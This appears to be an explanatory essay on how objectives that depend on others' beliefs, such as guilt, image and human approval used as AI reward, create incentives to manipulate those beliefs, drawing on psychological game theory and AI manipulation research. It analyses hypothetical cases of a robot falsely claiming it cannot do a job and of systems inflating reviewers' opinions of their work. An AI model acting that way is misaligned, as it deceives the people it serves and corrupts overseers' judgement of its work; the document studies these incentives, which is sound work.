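# How AI objectives that depend on others' beliefs create incentives to manipulate those beliefs

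## Objectives that depend on what others believe

A belief-dependent objective is a reward or utility whose value depends on what somebody believes as well as on what happens. People act on such objectives when they try not to disappoint a friend or worry about what the neighbours think. Designers sometimes give AI systems these objectives on purpose, and sometimes do so by accident when they reward a system for a person's good opinion of its work. An agent with such an objective can do better by changing either what people get or what they believe. Economists have developed much of the theory for people since the late 1980s, under the name psychological game theory.

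One of their simplest examples is a taxi ride. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe a traveller who feels guilty if she lets others down, and who therefore tips foreign taxi drivers exactly what she thinks they expect. She has M dollars in her wallet and gives a tip t. What a party actually receives is its material payoff: t for the driver, M − t for her. The driver's expectation, τ, is the material payoff he believes he will get, averaged over whatever he thinks may happen. Her utility is

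(M − t) − θ · max(0, τ − t)

where θ measures her sensitivity to guilt. The last term is zero if the tip meets the driver's expectation, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

If θ is greater than 1, she tips exactly τ. Below τ, each extra dollar she tips spares her θ dollars' worth of guilt, which is more than the dollar she gives up. Once the tip reaches τ, she has no guilt left to reduce, so tipping more only loses her money. For example, if she has 20 dollars, θ = 2 and the driver expects 5, her utility is 10 if she tips nothing, 13 if she tips 3, 15 if she tips 5 and 14 if she tips 6. If θ is below 1, each dollar she tips spares her less than a dollar's worth of guilt, so she tips nothing.

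She can't see τ, so she has to guess it. Her guess is a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another party believes. A first-order belief is about what people do and what comes of it. If she is unsure of τ, each extra dollar still costs her a dollar for certain, but it spares her guilt only if the driver expects more than she has offered so far. She should therefore raise the tip until the probability that he expects more has fallen to 1/θ. For θ = 2, she should tip the median of her guesses.

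At the best tip her utility is M − τ, so she is 3 dollars better off with a driver who expects 2 dollars than with one who expects 5. She would therefore have a reason to lower his expectation beforehand if she could. The model also assumes that she responds the same way to any expectation, however high. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this may be unrealistic. A driver who expects the whole wallet might strike her as obnoxious, and she might enjoy giving him nothing.

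Ordinary game theory cannot express any of this, because it attaches utility to outcomes alone. The driver makes no move and the two never meet again, so the tip determines the outcome. Whatever utility each tip is assigned, the best tip would be the same whether the driver expected 2 dollars or 5. Adding altruism or a dislike of inequality does not help, since those also depend only on who ends up with what. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, who pioneered the field in 1989, gave the example of a woman who can send a man flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising him. She sends chocolates if he expects flowers, and flowers if he expects chocolates. The only equilibrium therefore has her choosing at random with equal odds, whereas an ordinary finite game in which only one player moves always has an equilibrium without randomising.

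*Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) gives an example in which Bob can take 4 dollars for himself or split them evenly with Ann, who has no say. If Ann thinks he will share with probability a, she expects 2a dollars. Taking everything gives Bob a payoff of 4 − 2aθ, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt, and sharing gives him 2 with no guilt. He therefore shares when aθ is at least 1. Bob cannot observe a, so he relies on his own estimate of it, which is a second-order belief. If θ = 2, he shares when he thinks Ann puts the probability at one half or more, and otherwise takes everything.

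### Guilt, disappointment, image and reciprocity

The tipper and Bob both have guilt aversion, a loss of utility in proportion to how far another party's payoff falls short of that party's expectation:

own payoff − θ · max(0, other's expectation − other's payoff)

Replace the other person's expectation and payoff with one's own and the result is aversion to disappointment:

own payoff − θ · max(0, own expectation − own payoff)

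Dufwenberg notes that he has just failed to win a million dollars and does not mind at all, but he would mind a great deal if he had been about to win a million at poker and his opponent had drawn the one card that beat him. In both formulas, the reference belief (the belief that the objective compares with the outcome) is the expectation someone held at the start.

With disappointment, unlike guilt, a person's expectation depends partly on his own plans, so the plan changes the value of the act. For example, a person with θ = 2 might choose between a sure 60 cents and a coin toss for 2 dollars or nothing. If he planned to take the sure 60 cents, he expects 60 cents and does best to take it (a utility of 0.60, against 0.40 for the toss). If he planned to toss, he expects a dollar and does best to toss (0, against −0.20 for the sure 60 cents). Both plans are consistent, but he is happier with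 the first, which gives him the lower expectation.

Concern for one's image depends on what an observer believes afterwards:

own payoff + θ · (observer's probability that one behaved well − observer's probability that one behaved badly)

This formula fits people who give to charity openly but seldom anonymously. A variant replaces the probabilities with the observer's estimate of a trait, such as how altruistic the person is. An approval objective, which rises with an evaluator's opinion of an agent or its work, has the same form.

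How far concern for one's image leads to good conduct depends on what the observer can see. In a 2018 model by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell, a person rolls a die in private and reports a number from 0 to 5, which is also her payment in dollars. Her utility is the payment minus θ times the amount by which an audience believes she overstated, so it does not depend directly on the true roll. If the audience expected honesty, a false report of 5 would raise no suspicion, so honesty cannot be an equilibrium however large θ is. If the audience expected everybody to report 5, it would put the average overstatement at 2.5, and for θ above 2 she would do better to report 0. With θ above 2, the equilibrium therefore involves partial lying. If the audience can see the die, anyone with θ above 1 reports truthfully.

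Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, also depends on beliefs, because how kind an act is depends on what the actor expected to come of it. Suppose Ann can either accept an arrangement that leaves Bob 5 dollars or let Bob decide which of them gets 9 dollars and which gets 1. Letting him decide is generous if she thinks he will take the 9, but if she expects him to give her the 9, she is trying to leave him with 1. A reciprocal Bob therefore does the opposite of what he thinks she expected, giving her the 9 dollars if he thinks she expected him to keep them. A guilt-averse Bob would lean the other way, because the more she counts on him for the 9 dollars, the worse he feels about keeping them.

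### How such objectives get into AI systems

Some researchers make an agent's reward depend on what others believe. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, selfish learners often fail to cooperate, and one remedy is to add a guilt term to the reward. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called ToMAGA, whose penalty grows with the gap between what it thinks its partner expects and what the partner gets.

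Some guilt penalties, however, don't depend on beliefs. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of agents to choose between a safe payoff and a lottery that also affected a partner. Their penalty applies when a risky choice leaves the partner with less than the lottery's average payout. That average doesn't depend on what the partner believes, so an agent can't shrink the penalty by telling its partner anything. The agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for human participants in the same kind of task. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mehta and Shah estimated the size of the penalty from 40 people's happiness ratings, got 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, and trained each version of the agents from a single random seed.

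A prompt can set a language model's objective, as a reward can. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, gave three open-weight models one-shot games and told them what percentage of the wider community thought it good to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, where both players benefit if either one pays a cost, the models cooperated less as community support rose when they had no further guidance, apparently because a cooperative partner is safe to exploit. When the prompt added that the user cared about money, consistency between belief and action, and conforming to the community, the models cooperated more as support rose.

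In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, models that received the full instructions and were asked to state a belief publicly increasingly endorsed cooperation as community support rose, but almost never cooperated. Without the public statement, the same instructions produced substantial cooperation once support passed 50%. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that stating a belief is an easy way to conform. They used a single English prompt template, and the community was only a percentage in the prompt, so the models had nobody to manipulate. The experiment is still a decent illustration of how a model can endorse an action instead of taking it when its objective rewards both.

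The accidental route is probably more important, since it requires no interest in guilt or image. When a developer uses a person's judgement as the reward, the system's objective depends on what that person believes about its work. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that a system can game approval, clicks or watch time by manipulating people, even if no designer intended it. They say that a system has an incentive to influence a belief when its actions can affect its reward through that belief. A system with this incentive may still not act on it, because it may have too little data, training or ability to find that path to reward. A system that optimises over a long period has more chances to find it than one that optimises a single step.

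Some theorists argue that psychological game theory is unnecessary, because one can give a passive observer a fictitious move in which he reports his belief and is rewarded for accuracy, then treat the report as an ordinary outcome. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that this misdescribes a situation in which the observer does nothing. A person who rates an AI system's answers does make a move, and the rating is an ordinary outcome, but it is only as accurate as the belief it is based on.

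### Informing, managing expectations, deceiving and manipulating

Much influence on beliefs is harmless or welcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes the objectionable kind by how it works. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation influences a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Under this definition, an attempt can count as manipulation even if it fails.

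Informing is telling someone something true and relevant and leaving them to weigh it. Expectation management is any act, honest or not, that aims to raise or lower what others expect. A builder can manage a client's expectations by informing them of a realistic finishing date, or by deceptively adding a month to look punctual later.

Many definitions of manipulation also require that it be covert. Carroll and colleagues use covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of the attempt, along with incentive, intent and harm, to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges the philosopher Michael Klenk's argument that there are counterexamples to the covertness requirement. It also grants that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain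 some of each.

The word "deliberately" is difficult to apply to a machine. A survey, *AI Deception* (2025), omits it and counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system. Ward and colleagues, as cited in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), keep more of the ordinary meaning by requiring that the target accept something false and that the deceiver not act as though it were true. Under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. An experimenter can check this by changing the conditions and watching what the agent does.

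Two robots have the guilt objective with θ = 2, and each has an owner who expects it to carry some boxes upstairs, a job worth 5 to her. The first robot can't lift the boxes. If it keeps quiet and fails, it scores −10. If it truthfully says that it can't do the job and she believes it, her expectation and its penalty both drop to zero. The second robot can lift the boxes, but it would score −3 for doing the job. It falsely says that it can't, so that she will ask for less, and also scores zero.

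Both robots gain by saying the same sentence, and the formula alone doesn't distinguish them, so benefit to the speaker can't be what makes an utterance manipulative. The first robot informs its owner, because its claim is true and she can now find someone else to carry the boxes. The second manipulates its owner by deceiving her. She accepts something false and loses a service worth 5 to her, while the robot does not act as though the claim were true (it might well move the same boxes when they block its charger). A robot can also misrepresent its ability without saying anything false, for example if it manages the job nine times out of ten but mentions only the one failure so that she will conclude it can't do the job.

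Silence is harder to classify as manipulation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote an example by Nielsen and Sebald in which Ann would like to skip Bob's birthday party to take an exam the next morning. She could take the exam two weeks later, but Bob doesn't know about the second date. As long as he doesn't, he accepts her excuse, doesn't expect her to come and isn't let down, so she has a reason to leave him unaware. Ann has not caused a false belief, so her silence isn't deception under a definition that requires her to cause one. But she is withholding the one fact Bob would need to judge her excuse, and if she does so to keep his expectations low, that is closer to manipulating him than to just failing to inform him.

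## When it pays to change a belief instead of an outcome

The guilt-averse traveller is better off with a driver who expects a small tip, so she could try to lower her driver's expectation during the ride, for instance by remarking that nobody tips much where she comes from. Her tip affects her objective through the outcome channel, which is the part of an action's effect that comes from changing what happens to others, such as how much the driver gets. Her remark affects it through the belief channel, the part that comes from changing what others believe, such as how much he expects.

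An action can change both an outcome and someone's beliefs, and one change can advance the agent's objective while the other hinders it. In *Dynamic psychological games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) describe a doctor who has diagnosed a serious illness and cares about both his patient's health and her anxiety. Prescribing the best treatment for her health would also reveal how serious her illness is. If he gives her anxiety enough weight, he has a reason to prescribe a milder treatment so that she doesn't find out.

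An agent has an incentive to manipulate a belief if its objective depends on that belief, it can act while the belief can still change, and changing the belief is easier than improving the outcome.

### Talking the driver down

Suppose the traveller has 10 dollars and θ = 2, and the driver expects a tip of 4. If she says nothing, she tips 4 and her utility is 6. If she spends the equivalent of 1 dollar talking his expectation down to 1, she can tip 1, and her utility is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. She gains 2 dollars and he loses 3, with the difference spent on the talk. He gets exactly what he expects in both cases, so someone who checked only whether he was disappointed would see no difference.

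The talk helps her only because it lets her tip less without guilt. If she tipped 1 without talking, she would feel 6 units of guilt, and the talk removes all of them. If she talked and then tipped 4 anyway, she would waste a dollar, since a tip of 4 would cause no guilt even without the talk.

Closing a dollar of the shortfall costs her a dollar if she tips and about 33 cents if she talks. She would pay up to 3 dollars for this talk. Suppose the talk might fail, and she finds out before she tips. Her utility is then 8 if it works and 5 if it doesn't, compared with 6 if she doesn't try, so the talk is worth trying if it works more than one time in three. She might also combine talking and tipping. If persuasion gets harder as it goes on, so that lowering his expectation by d dollars costs d²/4, she should stop at 2 dollars, because beyond that point more persuasion costs more than it saves.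 She then tips 2 dollars, and her utility is 7.

Once θ is above 1, making her more sensitive to guilt doesn't protect the driver. She tips whatever he expects, so the original talk gains her the same 2 dollars whether θ is 2 or 20. Making her less sensitive doesn't reliably stop the talk either. With θ = 0.5, she tips nothing regardless of what he expects, but talking still raises her utility from 8 to 8.5. For any θ between 1/3 and 1, she talks to reduce her guilt and still doesn't tip.

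### Which expectation counts

This assumes that she feels guilty about falling short of what the driver expects after the talk. If her guilt depends on the 4 dollars he originally expected, she still does best to tip 4, and paying for the talk leaves her with 5 instead of 6. So she gains from changing his belief only if she does so before it becomes the reference belief.

In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) let a player's utility depend only on how the game ends and on the beliefs she holds before it begins. In the taxi example, the relevant belief is the traveller's initial estimate of what the driver expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), whose version of the tipping game also has θ = 2, say that this theory is enough to describe the game. But if the traveller can talk before she tips, the theory gives her no reason to, because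 her utility depends on a belief she held before the ride, which nothing she says can change.

In the 2009 theory, utility can depend on beliefs that players revise during the game, and on other people's beliefs and plans. One example is an unemployed woman whose neighbour pays for her benefits through his taxes. He judges her talent by how hard she looks for work, and his respect for her depends on that judgment. She cares about what he ends up believing, so she can try to influence him through everything she lets him see during her search. Approval objectives also depend on the evaluator's final opinion, so the agent can try to influence that opinion until the evaluator gives a verdict.

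Letting utilities depend on other people's beliefs makes a limited difference by itself. Battigalli and Dufwenberg find that if only beliefs held before play count, a game in which each player's utility depends on everyone's beliefs has the same equilibria as some game in which it depends only on that player's own beliefs. Manipulation during play becomes possible because they also let utilities depend on later beliefs.

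The guilt formula in the 2009 paper still uses what the other party *initially* expected. A traveller with this formula gains nothing from talking to the driver during the game, but she does gain from talking to the driver before it starts. Talking during the ride is therefore worth 2 dollars to her if the modeller starts the game when the taxi stops at her hotel, but nothing if the game starts when the driver picks her up. The formula doesn't determine which starting point is right. For people this is an empirical question, and it is relevant evidence that some go out of their way to avoid being expected to give at all. The designer of an AI system can choose the starting point, and so can deliberately fix the reference belief early.

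Players can still influence each other's beliefs when the reference belief is an initial belief, because a guilt-averse player has to estimate that belief and can revise the estimate. In the 2009 paper's main example, Ann can end a partnership, which gives her and Bob 1 dollar each, or trust Bob with 4 dollars, which he can share equally or grab. Bob's guilt works as it did when Ann had no choice to make. With a guilt sensitivity of 2.5, he shares if β is above 0.4, where β is his estimate of the probability that Ann initially gave to his sharing.

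If Ann cares only about money, she trusts Bob only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to share, since otherwise she would take the sure dollar. Bob can work this out, so when she trusts him, he concludes that β is at least 0.5 and shares. If she foresees this, she trusts him with complete confidence. Her choice alone has raised his estimate of what she expects, and he has learned something true. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, in which players treat a move as evidence of what the person who made it believes.

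Ann's move can be more persuasive if she has smaller options to pass up. Suppose Bob's sensitivity is only 1.5, so that he shares only if β is above two thirds. Trusting him with 4 dollars then doesn't raise β enough. Now suppose Ann can also choose smaller projects, so that an equal split would give each of them 1.25, 1.50, 1.75 or 2 dollars. She would choose the smallest project over a sure dollar only if she thought the chance of sharing was at least 80%, so Bob would share if she chose it. That makes the smallest project as good as a sure 1.25 dollars, so she would choose the next one up only if she thought the chance was at least 83%. The same reasoning applies to each larger project, and the threshold reaches 87.5% for the largest, so Ann chooses that one and Bob shares. Battigalli and Dufwenberg state the general result that, with L equally spaced projects, the argument works whenever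 Bob's sensitivity is above 1 + 1/L.

An analyst may miss this kind of influence, depending on the solution concept they use. In a sequential equilibrium, a standard concept that the 2009 paper extends to psychological games, players start with correct beliefs about what the others believe and interpret any unexpected move as a mistake. With Bob's sensitivity back at 2.5, the trust game has a sequential equilibrium in which Ann never trusts him. If she did, he would still think she had expected nothing from him, so he would take the 4 dollars without guilt.

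Battigalli and Dufwenberg call it questionable to assume that people never revise their estimates of what others expect, especially where people care about each other's intentions. Under that assumption, Bob could repay an unexpectedly generous act by Ann with unkindness because he had always thought she meant him harm and never reconsidered. They also give a game in which forward induction leads to an outcome that no sequential equilibrium produces, so the choice of solution concept can change the prediction. An analyst who assumes that these estimates are fixed will miss any incentive to change them.

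### The conditions as a causal diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check the first two conditions without any numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and connect an agent's decision, the things it might affect and its utility. In their terms, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the effect of its decision on X, taken by itself, makes a difference to its utility. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

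E[U with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U]

where U is utility, E is the expected value given what the agent has observed, d is an alternative decision, and everything that doesn't depend on X stays as the optimal policy leaves it.

In the original taxi example, if the traveller's guilt depends on the driver's later expectation, her best decision is to talk and tip 1, which gives her a utility of 8. If his expectation were put back to 4, as though she had kept quiet, but the tip and the 1 she loses by talking stayed the same, her utility would be 10 − 1 − 1 − 6 = 2. Because this differs from 8, she has an instrumental control incentive on his expectation.

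Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path, or chain of arrows, runs from the decision through X to the utility. For a belief-dependent objective, X is the belief. The diagram needs separate nodes for the driver's expectation before and after the talk, because the talk affects only the later one. The path is complete if her utility depends on the later expectation, but if it depends on the earlier one, there is no path and so no incentive.

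She would still be 3 dollars better off if he had expected only 1 dollar from the start. Everitt and colleagues use a separate term for this, value of control, which a variable has if the agent would gain from setting it, whether or not the agent can. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a preprint on the same framework, points out that an earlier definition of incentives overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour because it included events the agent cannot feasibly bring about.

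A decision can also have no effect on the belief. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg retell a model by Bernheim in which people differ in how bright they like their clothes, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each person wants to wear their favourite brightness, but also wants others to think that their taste is exactly 1, the fashionable level. If others can judge only by the clothes, everybody may end up wearing 1. If others later find out each person's true taste, people care about their image just as much, but their clothes no longer affect it, so they all wear what they like.

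A path shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram of the taxi ride is the same whether the talk lowers the driver's expectation by 3 dollars or by 3 cents.

Even when the model has numbers, the definition of an instrumental control incentive leaves out the cost of changing the belief, because it covers only the effect that passes through the belief. Take the traveller with θ = 0.5, who tips nothing, and suppose that talking to the driver to lower his expectation to 1 would cost her 2 dollars. Her utility is 8 if she keeps quiet. It would be 9.5 if his expectation were 1 and nothing else had changed, so she has an instrumental control incentive on his expectation. But paying for the talk would leave her with 7.5, so she keeps quiet. The third condition therefore has to be checked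 separately, because it can fail even when the diagram has a complete path.

The diagram also doesn't show how skilled the decision-maker is at changing beliefs. An arrow from decision to belief means that some available action could change the belief, but the traveller may be a poor talker. The definition also concerns optimal policies, which a trained system may not have reached.

When a coding system seeks a reviewer's approval, both honest work and manipulation act through the reviewer's opinion. Even if the system only writes good code, it succeeds because the reviewer reads the code and likes it. We can separate manipulation from honest work by asking how much the reviewer's opinion would have risen if the code had stayed the same.

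### Which way each objective pushes

The arrows have no plus or minus signs, so one needs the formula to see which way an agent would push a belief. A guilt-averse agent gains from lowering the other party's expectations, but only until the other party expects no more than the agent already planned to give.

A wish to surprise also makes low expectations attractive. Ruffle, in *Gift giving with emotions*, models surprise, disappointment, embarrassment and pride by comparing the gift that people believe they will give or receive with the actual gift. A simple objective for someone who enjoys pleasantly surprising others is

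own payoff + θ · max(0, other's payoff − other's expectation)

With θ = 0.5, a 20-dollar present for a friend who expects 15 dollars' worth gives the buyer 2.5 units of pleasure. Leading the friend to expect only 5 dollars' worth raises that to 7.5. Spending another 10 dollars on the present would add the same 5 units but cost twice that much, so this buyer would hint and never spend more. A buyer motivated by guilt gains nothing from lowering expectations further once the present meets them, but this buyer keeps gaining until the friend expects nothing. When the surprise depends on which gift arrives, as with the flowers and chocolates, the giver gains by making the other person expect the wrong one.

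An approval objective rewards an AI for raising the evaluator's opinion. Other concerns for image can reward seeming moderate instead. In Bernheim's model, for example, people with dull or very bright tastes want others to think their tastes are closer to the middle.

Wanting to seem kind is less obvious, because the belief to change is a belief about one's own expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a measure of kindness by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger: what a person thinks she is giving, minus the average of the most and the least she could have given. If Ann trusts Bob with the 4 dollars and thinks he will share with probability α, she thinks she is leaving him with 4 − 2α. Her only alternative leaves him with 1. Her kindness is therefore

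(4 − 2α) − ½ · [(4 − 2α) + 1] = 1.5 − α

Ann's trust in Bob is kindest if she expects nothing back, and two thirds less kind if she is certain that he will share. Bob has to rely on β, his estimate of how likely she thinks he is to share. If he is a reciprocal player with a sensitivity to kindness of 4/3, he shares only if β is at most 0.75. Ann would therefore like him to think that she expects little, and might tell him that he owes her nothing.

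Her behaviour limits how low she can make her expectations seem. If Bob knows that she cares only about money, he can infer from her trusting him that she thought he was at least 50% likely to share. With a sensitivity of 0.8, he would share only if he thought she had put the chance at 25% or less. No modest remark from her could convince him of that, so he grabs the money.

The same Ann would want a guilt-averse Bob to think that she was counting on him. In *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024) allow for both motives in one person. In their experiment with 320 students in Milan, they used a questionnaire to estimate how strongly people in Bob's position felt each motive. People differed, but guilt aversion was more common. Someone in Ann's position who knows nothing about her partner would therefore probably do better by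 appearing to count on him, though this would backfire with some partners.

The table gives the direction in which each objective pushes a belief if the three conditions hold.

| Objective | Belief it depends on | Direction that pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt aversion | What the other party expects to receive | Down | The traveller tells the driver that small tips are normal |
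| Approval | The evaluator's opinion of the agent or its work | Up | A system makes its work look better than it is |
| Wish to surprise | What the receiver expects to get | Down | The buyer hints at a smaller present |
| Wish to seem kind | What the other party thinks one expects in return | Down | Ann tells Bob that he owes her nothing |

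## Lowering expectations to avoid guilt

Suppose the traveller gets into the taxi and tells the driver that she won't be tipping. If he believes her, he expects nothing, so she tips nothing without guilt, and her remark comes true. If he doesn't believe her, and she can tell that he still expects 4 dollars, she tips 4 and her remark turns out to be false.

The same goes for any other amount she might name. In equilibrium, the driver correctly expects the tip, the traveller correctly guesses what he expects, and she has no reason to tip anything else. If θ is above 1, she tips exactly τ, so every τ from 0 to M (the contents of her wallet) is an equilibrium. She feels no guilt in any of them, because the driver gets what he expected. They differ only in how she and the driver divide the money, and a remark at the start of the ride could settle the split. If θ is below 1, the only equilibrium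 is the one in which he expects no tip and gets none.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use the same mechanism to explain why promises work. If Bob promises to share the money and Ann believes him, she expects more, and he shares because he would feel guilty about letting her down. They add that guilt doesn't guarantee a good outcome and that talk can also do harm. The traveller's remark lowers expectations instead of raising them, and it too comes true by changing how guilty the speaker would feel.

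A ban on lying would stop the robot that falsely claims it can't carry boxes, but it wouldn't stop the traveller. The driver accepts what she says, it comes true, and she acts on it. She hasn't deceived him under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires the target to accept something false. She has still cost him 4 dollars if he previously expected that much. Experience won't change his lowered expectation, because her tip matches what she told him.

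### Paying to leave quietly

It's easier to keep someone from forming an expectation than to talk them out of one. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University 10 dollars each to divide with an anonymous student. This is called a dictator game because the receiver has no say. After the dictators had chosen their gifts, but before the receivers had heard about the game, the experimenters offered to let the dictators take 9 dollars and leave instead. The receiver would then get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to share. Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted.

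Preferences about money alone can't explain this. A dictator who wanted as much money as possible could have kept all 10 dollars, and one who wanted the receiver to have some could have kept 9 and given away 1.

Guilt can explain the choice to leave. A dictator whose guilt sensitivity θ is above 1, and who thinks the receiver expects 5 dollars, gives 5 and keeps 5, so she gains 4 dollars by leaving with 9. A dictator who would have given nothing may also pay to leave, like a traveller who pays to talk but still doesn't tip. Dana and colleagues calculate that she will do this if the receiver expects 5 dollars and θ is between 0.2 and 1. They adapted their formula from the taxi example, adding a penalty for giving more than the receiver expects.

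The dictators might have left for other reasons, such as to escape responsibility for the receiver, to avoid having to choose, or because they assumed that the experimenters wanted them to take the offer. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with 45 more dictators. Of the 21 who played the same game as before, 9 left (43%, compared with 28% the first time). The other 24 played a private version, in which any gift would reach the receiver as an unexplained extra payment with a note of thanks for taking part. These dictators had the same choice and the same offer, but the receiver would never hear about the game even if they stayed, and only one of them left.

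Across the two ordinary games, 43 dictators had planned to give something, and 17 of them left instead. The guilt formula predicts more exits, because a dictator who cares only about money and guilt should leave whenever she has planned to give more than a dollar. Some of the 26 who stayed presumably cared about the receiver, as Dana and colleagues accept. In the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators gave money to someone who couldn't have been expecting any.

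People also avoid requests that they would feel bound to grant. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Gaertner in which a caller whose voice suggested that he was African American told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime. He then asked those still on the line to phone a tow truck for him. Liberals who heard the request were more likely than conservatives to help, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

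A quiet exit prevents disappointment, but it also stops the receiver from thinking badly of the dictator, so these experiments can't separate guilt from concern for one's image. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox compared people in Bob's position whose betrayal would be revealed to the other player with people whose betrayal would be obscured. The money at stake was the same, but more people betrayed the other player when the betrayal would be obscured. This is puzzling if guilt depends on what the other player expected at the start, because obscuring a betrayal changes neither that expectation nor what the other player receives. At least some people seem to care what the other person believes afterwards. They don't need to lower expectations in advance, since they can disappoint the other person and then cover it up.

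### Pleading ignorance

Unlike a dictator, who can keep quiet, an expert asked for advice has to say something. In *Evasion of guilt in expert advice*, Khalmetski models an adviser who may or may not know the facts and who feels guilty about letting the client down. Her guilt depends on the beliefs her message creates, not on its wording. In this model, an adviser who wants to hide what she knows pretends to know nothing instead of claiming to have seen different facts, which would raise the client's expectations further. According to an earlier version, *The Hidden Value of Lying* (2013), advisers do this even when they are free to say anything.

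For example, suppose a fund costs 30 dollars and is equally likely to return 100 dollars or nothing. Half of all advisers know which it will be. An adviser earns 20 dollars if the client buys, and she has θ = 0.5. If she knows that the fund is worthless, she has three options:

- She can say that the fund is good. A client who believes her expects 100 dollars and gets nothing, so she suffers 50 units of guilt and her utility is −30.
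- She can tell the truth. The client doesn't buy, and her utility is zero.
- She can say that she doesn't know. If the client suspects that advisers with bad news say this too, he puts the chance of a good fund at one in three and expects about 33 dollars. He still buys, she suffers about 17 units of guilt, and her utility is about 3.

So the adviser says she doesn't know. This works only because some advisers really don't know. If all advisers knew, the client would take her answer as bad news and keep his money.

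The client's suspicion also helps the adviser. If he believed every plea of ignorance, he would expect 50 dollars. She would then feel 25 units of guilt for a commission of 20, and would do better to tell him the truth. This example therefore has two equilibria. In one, advisers with bad news admit it and clients trust a plea of ignorance. In the other, advisers evade and clients are wary, and the clients' low expectations are self-fulfilling, as in the taxi example.

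*Deceptive Communication*, a working paper on people who can profit by hiding private information, offers some experimental evidence that senders prefer evading the truth to lying directly. The preference was stronger when they could evade by telling part of the truth, which suggests that they also care about their wording. Evading by falsely claiming ignorance is still a lie, unlike telling part of the truth, but that difference wouldn't matter to a sender who cared only about the beliefs she created.

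An adviser can also feel less guilty without lowering the customer's expectations. In *Sharing Guilt*, Inderst, Khalmetski and Ockenfels propose a model in which some of the adviser's guilt shifts to the customer if she could have avoided the disappointment herself. They warn that giving customers better access to information may therefore backfire. An adviser with this kind of guilt would have a reason to give the customer a long document that she won't read, because she could have avoided the disappointment by reading it.

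### How much people care about expectations

Economists disagree about how much people mind falling short of what others expect. Several early studies asked people how much money they thought the other player expected, and those who named higher amounts also gave more. Guilt aversion predicts this, but so does the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Someone who is going to be generous anyway may assume that everyone, including the recipient, expects generosity.

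*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) dealt with this by showing each giver the receiver's guess. The first experiment was a dictator game with 84 pairs of students at the Stockholm School of Economics. The receivers guessed how much givers would hand over, on average, out of 120 kronor (about 15 dollars), and the best guess won a prize. They didn't know that the givers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. On average they expected 32% of the money and got 24%. The correlation between the guess and the gift was −0.075, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

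The correlation was also close to zero in two other experiments with trust games, one of them nearly identical to a game that had produced some of the best-known evidence for guilt aversion. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that guilt aversion didn't matter much in any of the three experiments, and that false consensus may explain the earlier findings.

A correlation near zero could also mean that people respond to expectations in opposite ways. For example, suppose two givers each have 10 dollars and can give away either 5 or nothing. One is guilt-averse and loses 2 units of utility for every dollar her gift falls short of what the receiver expects. The other enjoys surprising people and gains 2 units for every dollar her gift exceeds what the receiver expects.

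| Receiver expects | Guilt-averse giver | Giver who likes to surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 dollar | Gives nothing (utility 8, against 5 for giving) | Gives 5 (utility 13, against 10 for keeping) |
| 4 dollars | Gives 5 (utility 5, against 2 for keeping) | Gives nothing (utility 10, against 7 for giving) |

With equal numbers of the two types, half of all givers would give when the receiver expects 4 dollars, and half would give when he expects 1. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that expectations don't matter. Yet both types have a reason to lower the receiver's expectation from 4 dollars to 1. The receiver loses 5 dollars if a guilt-averse giver does this, but gains 5 if a giver of the other type does.

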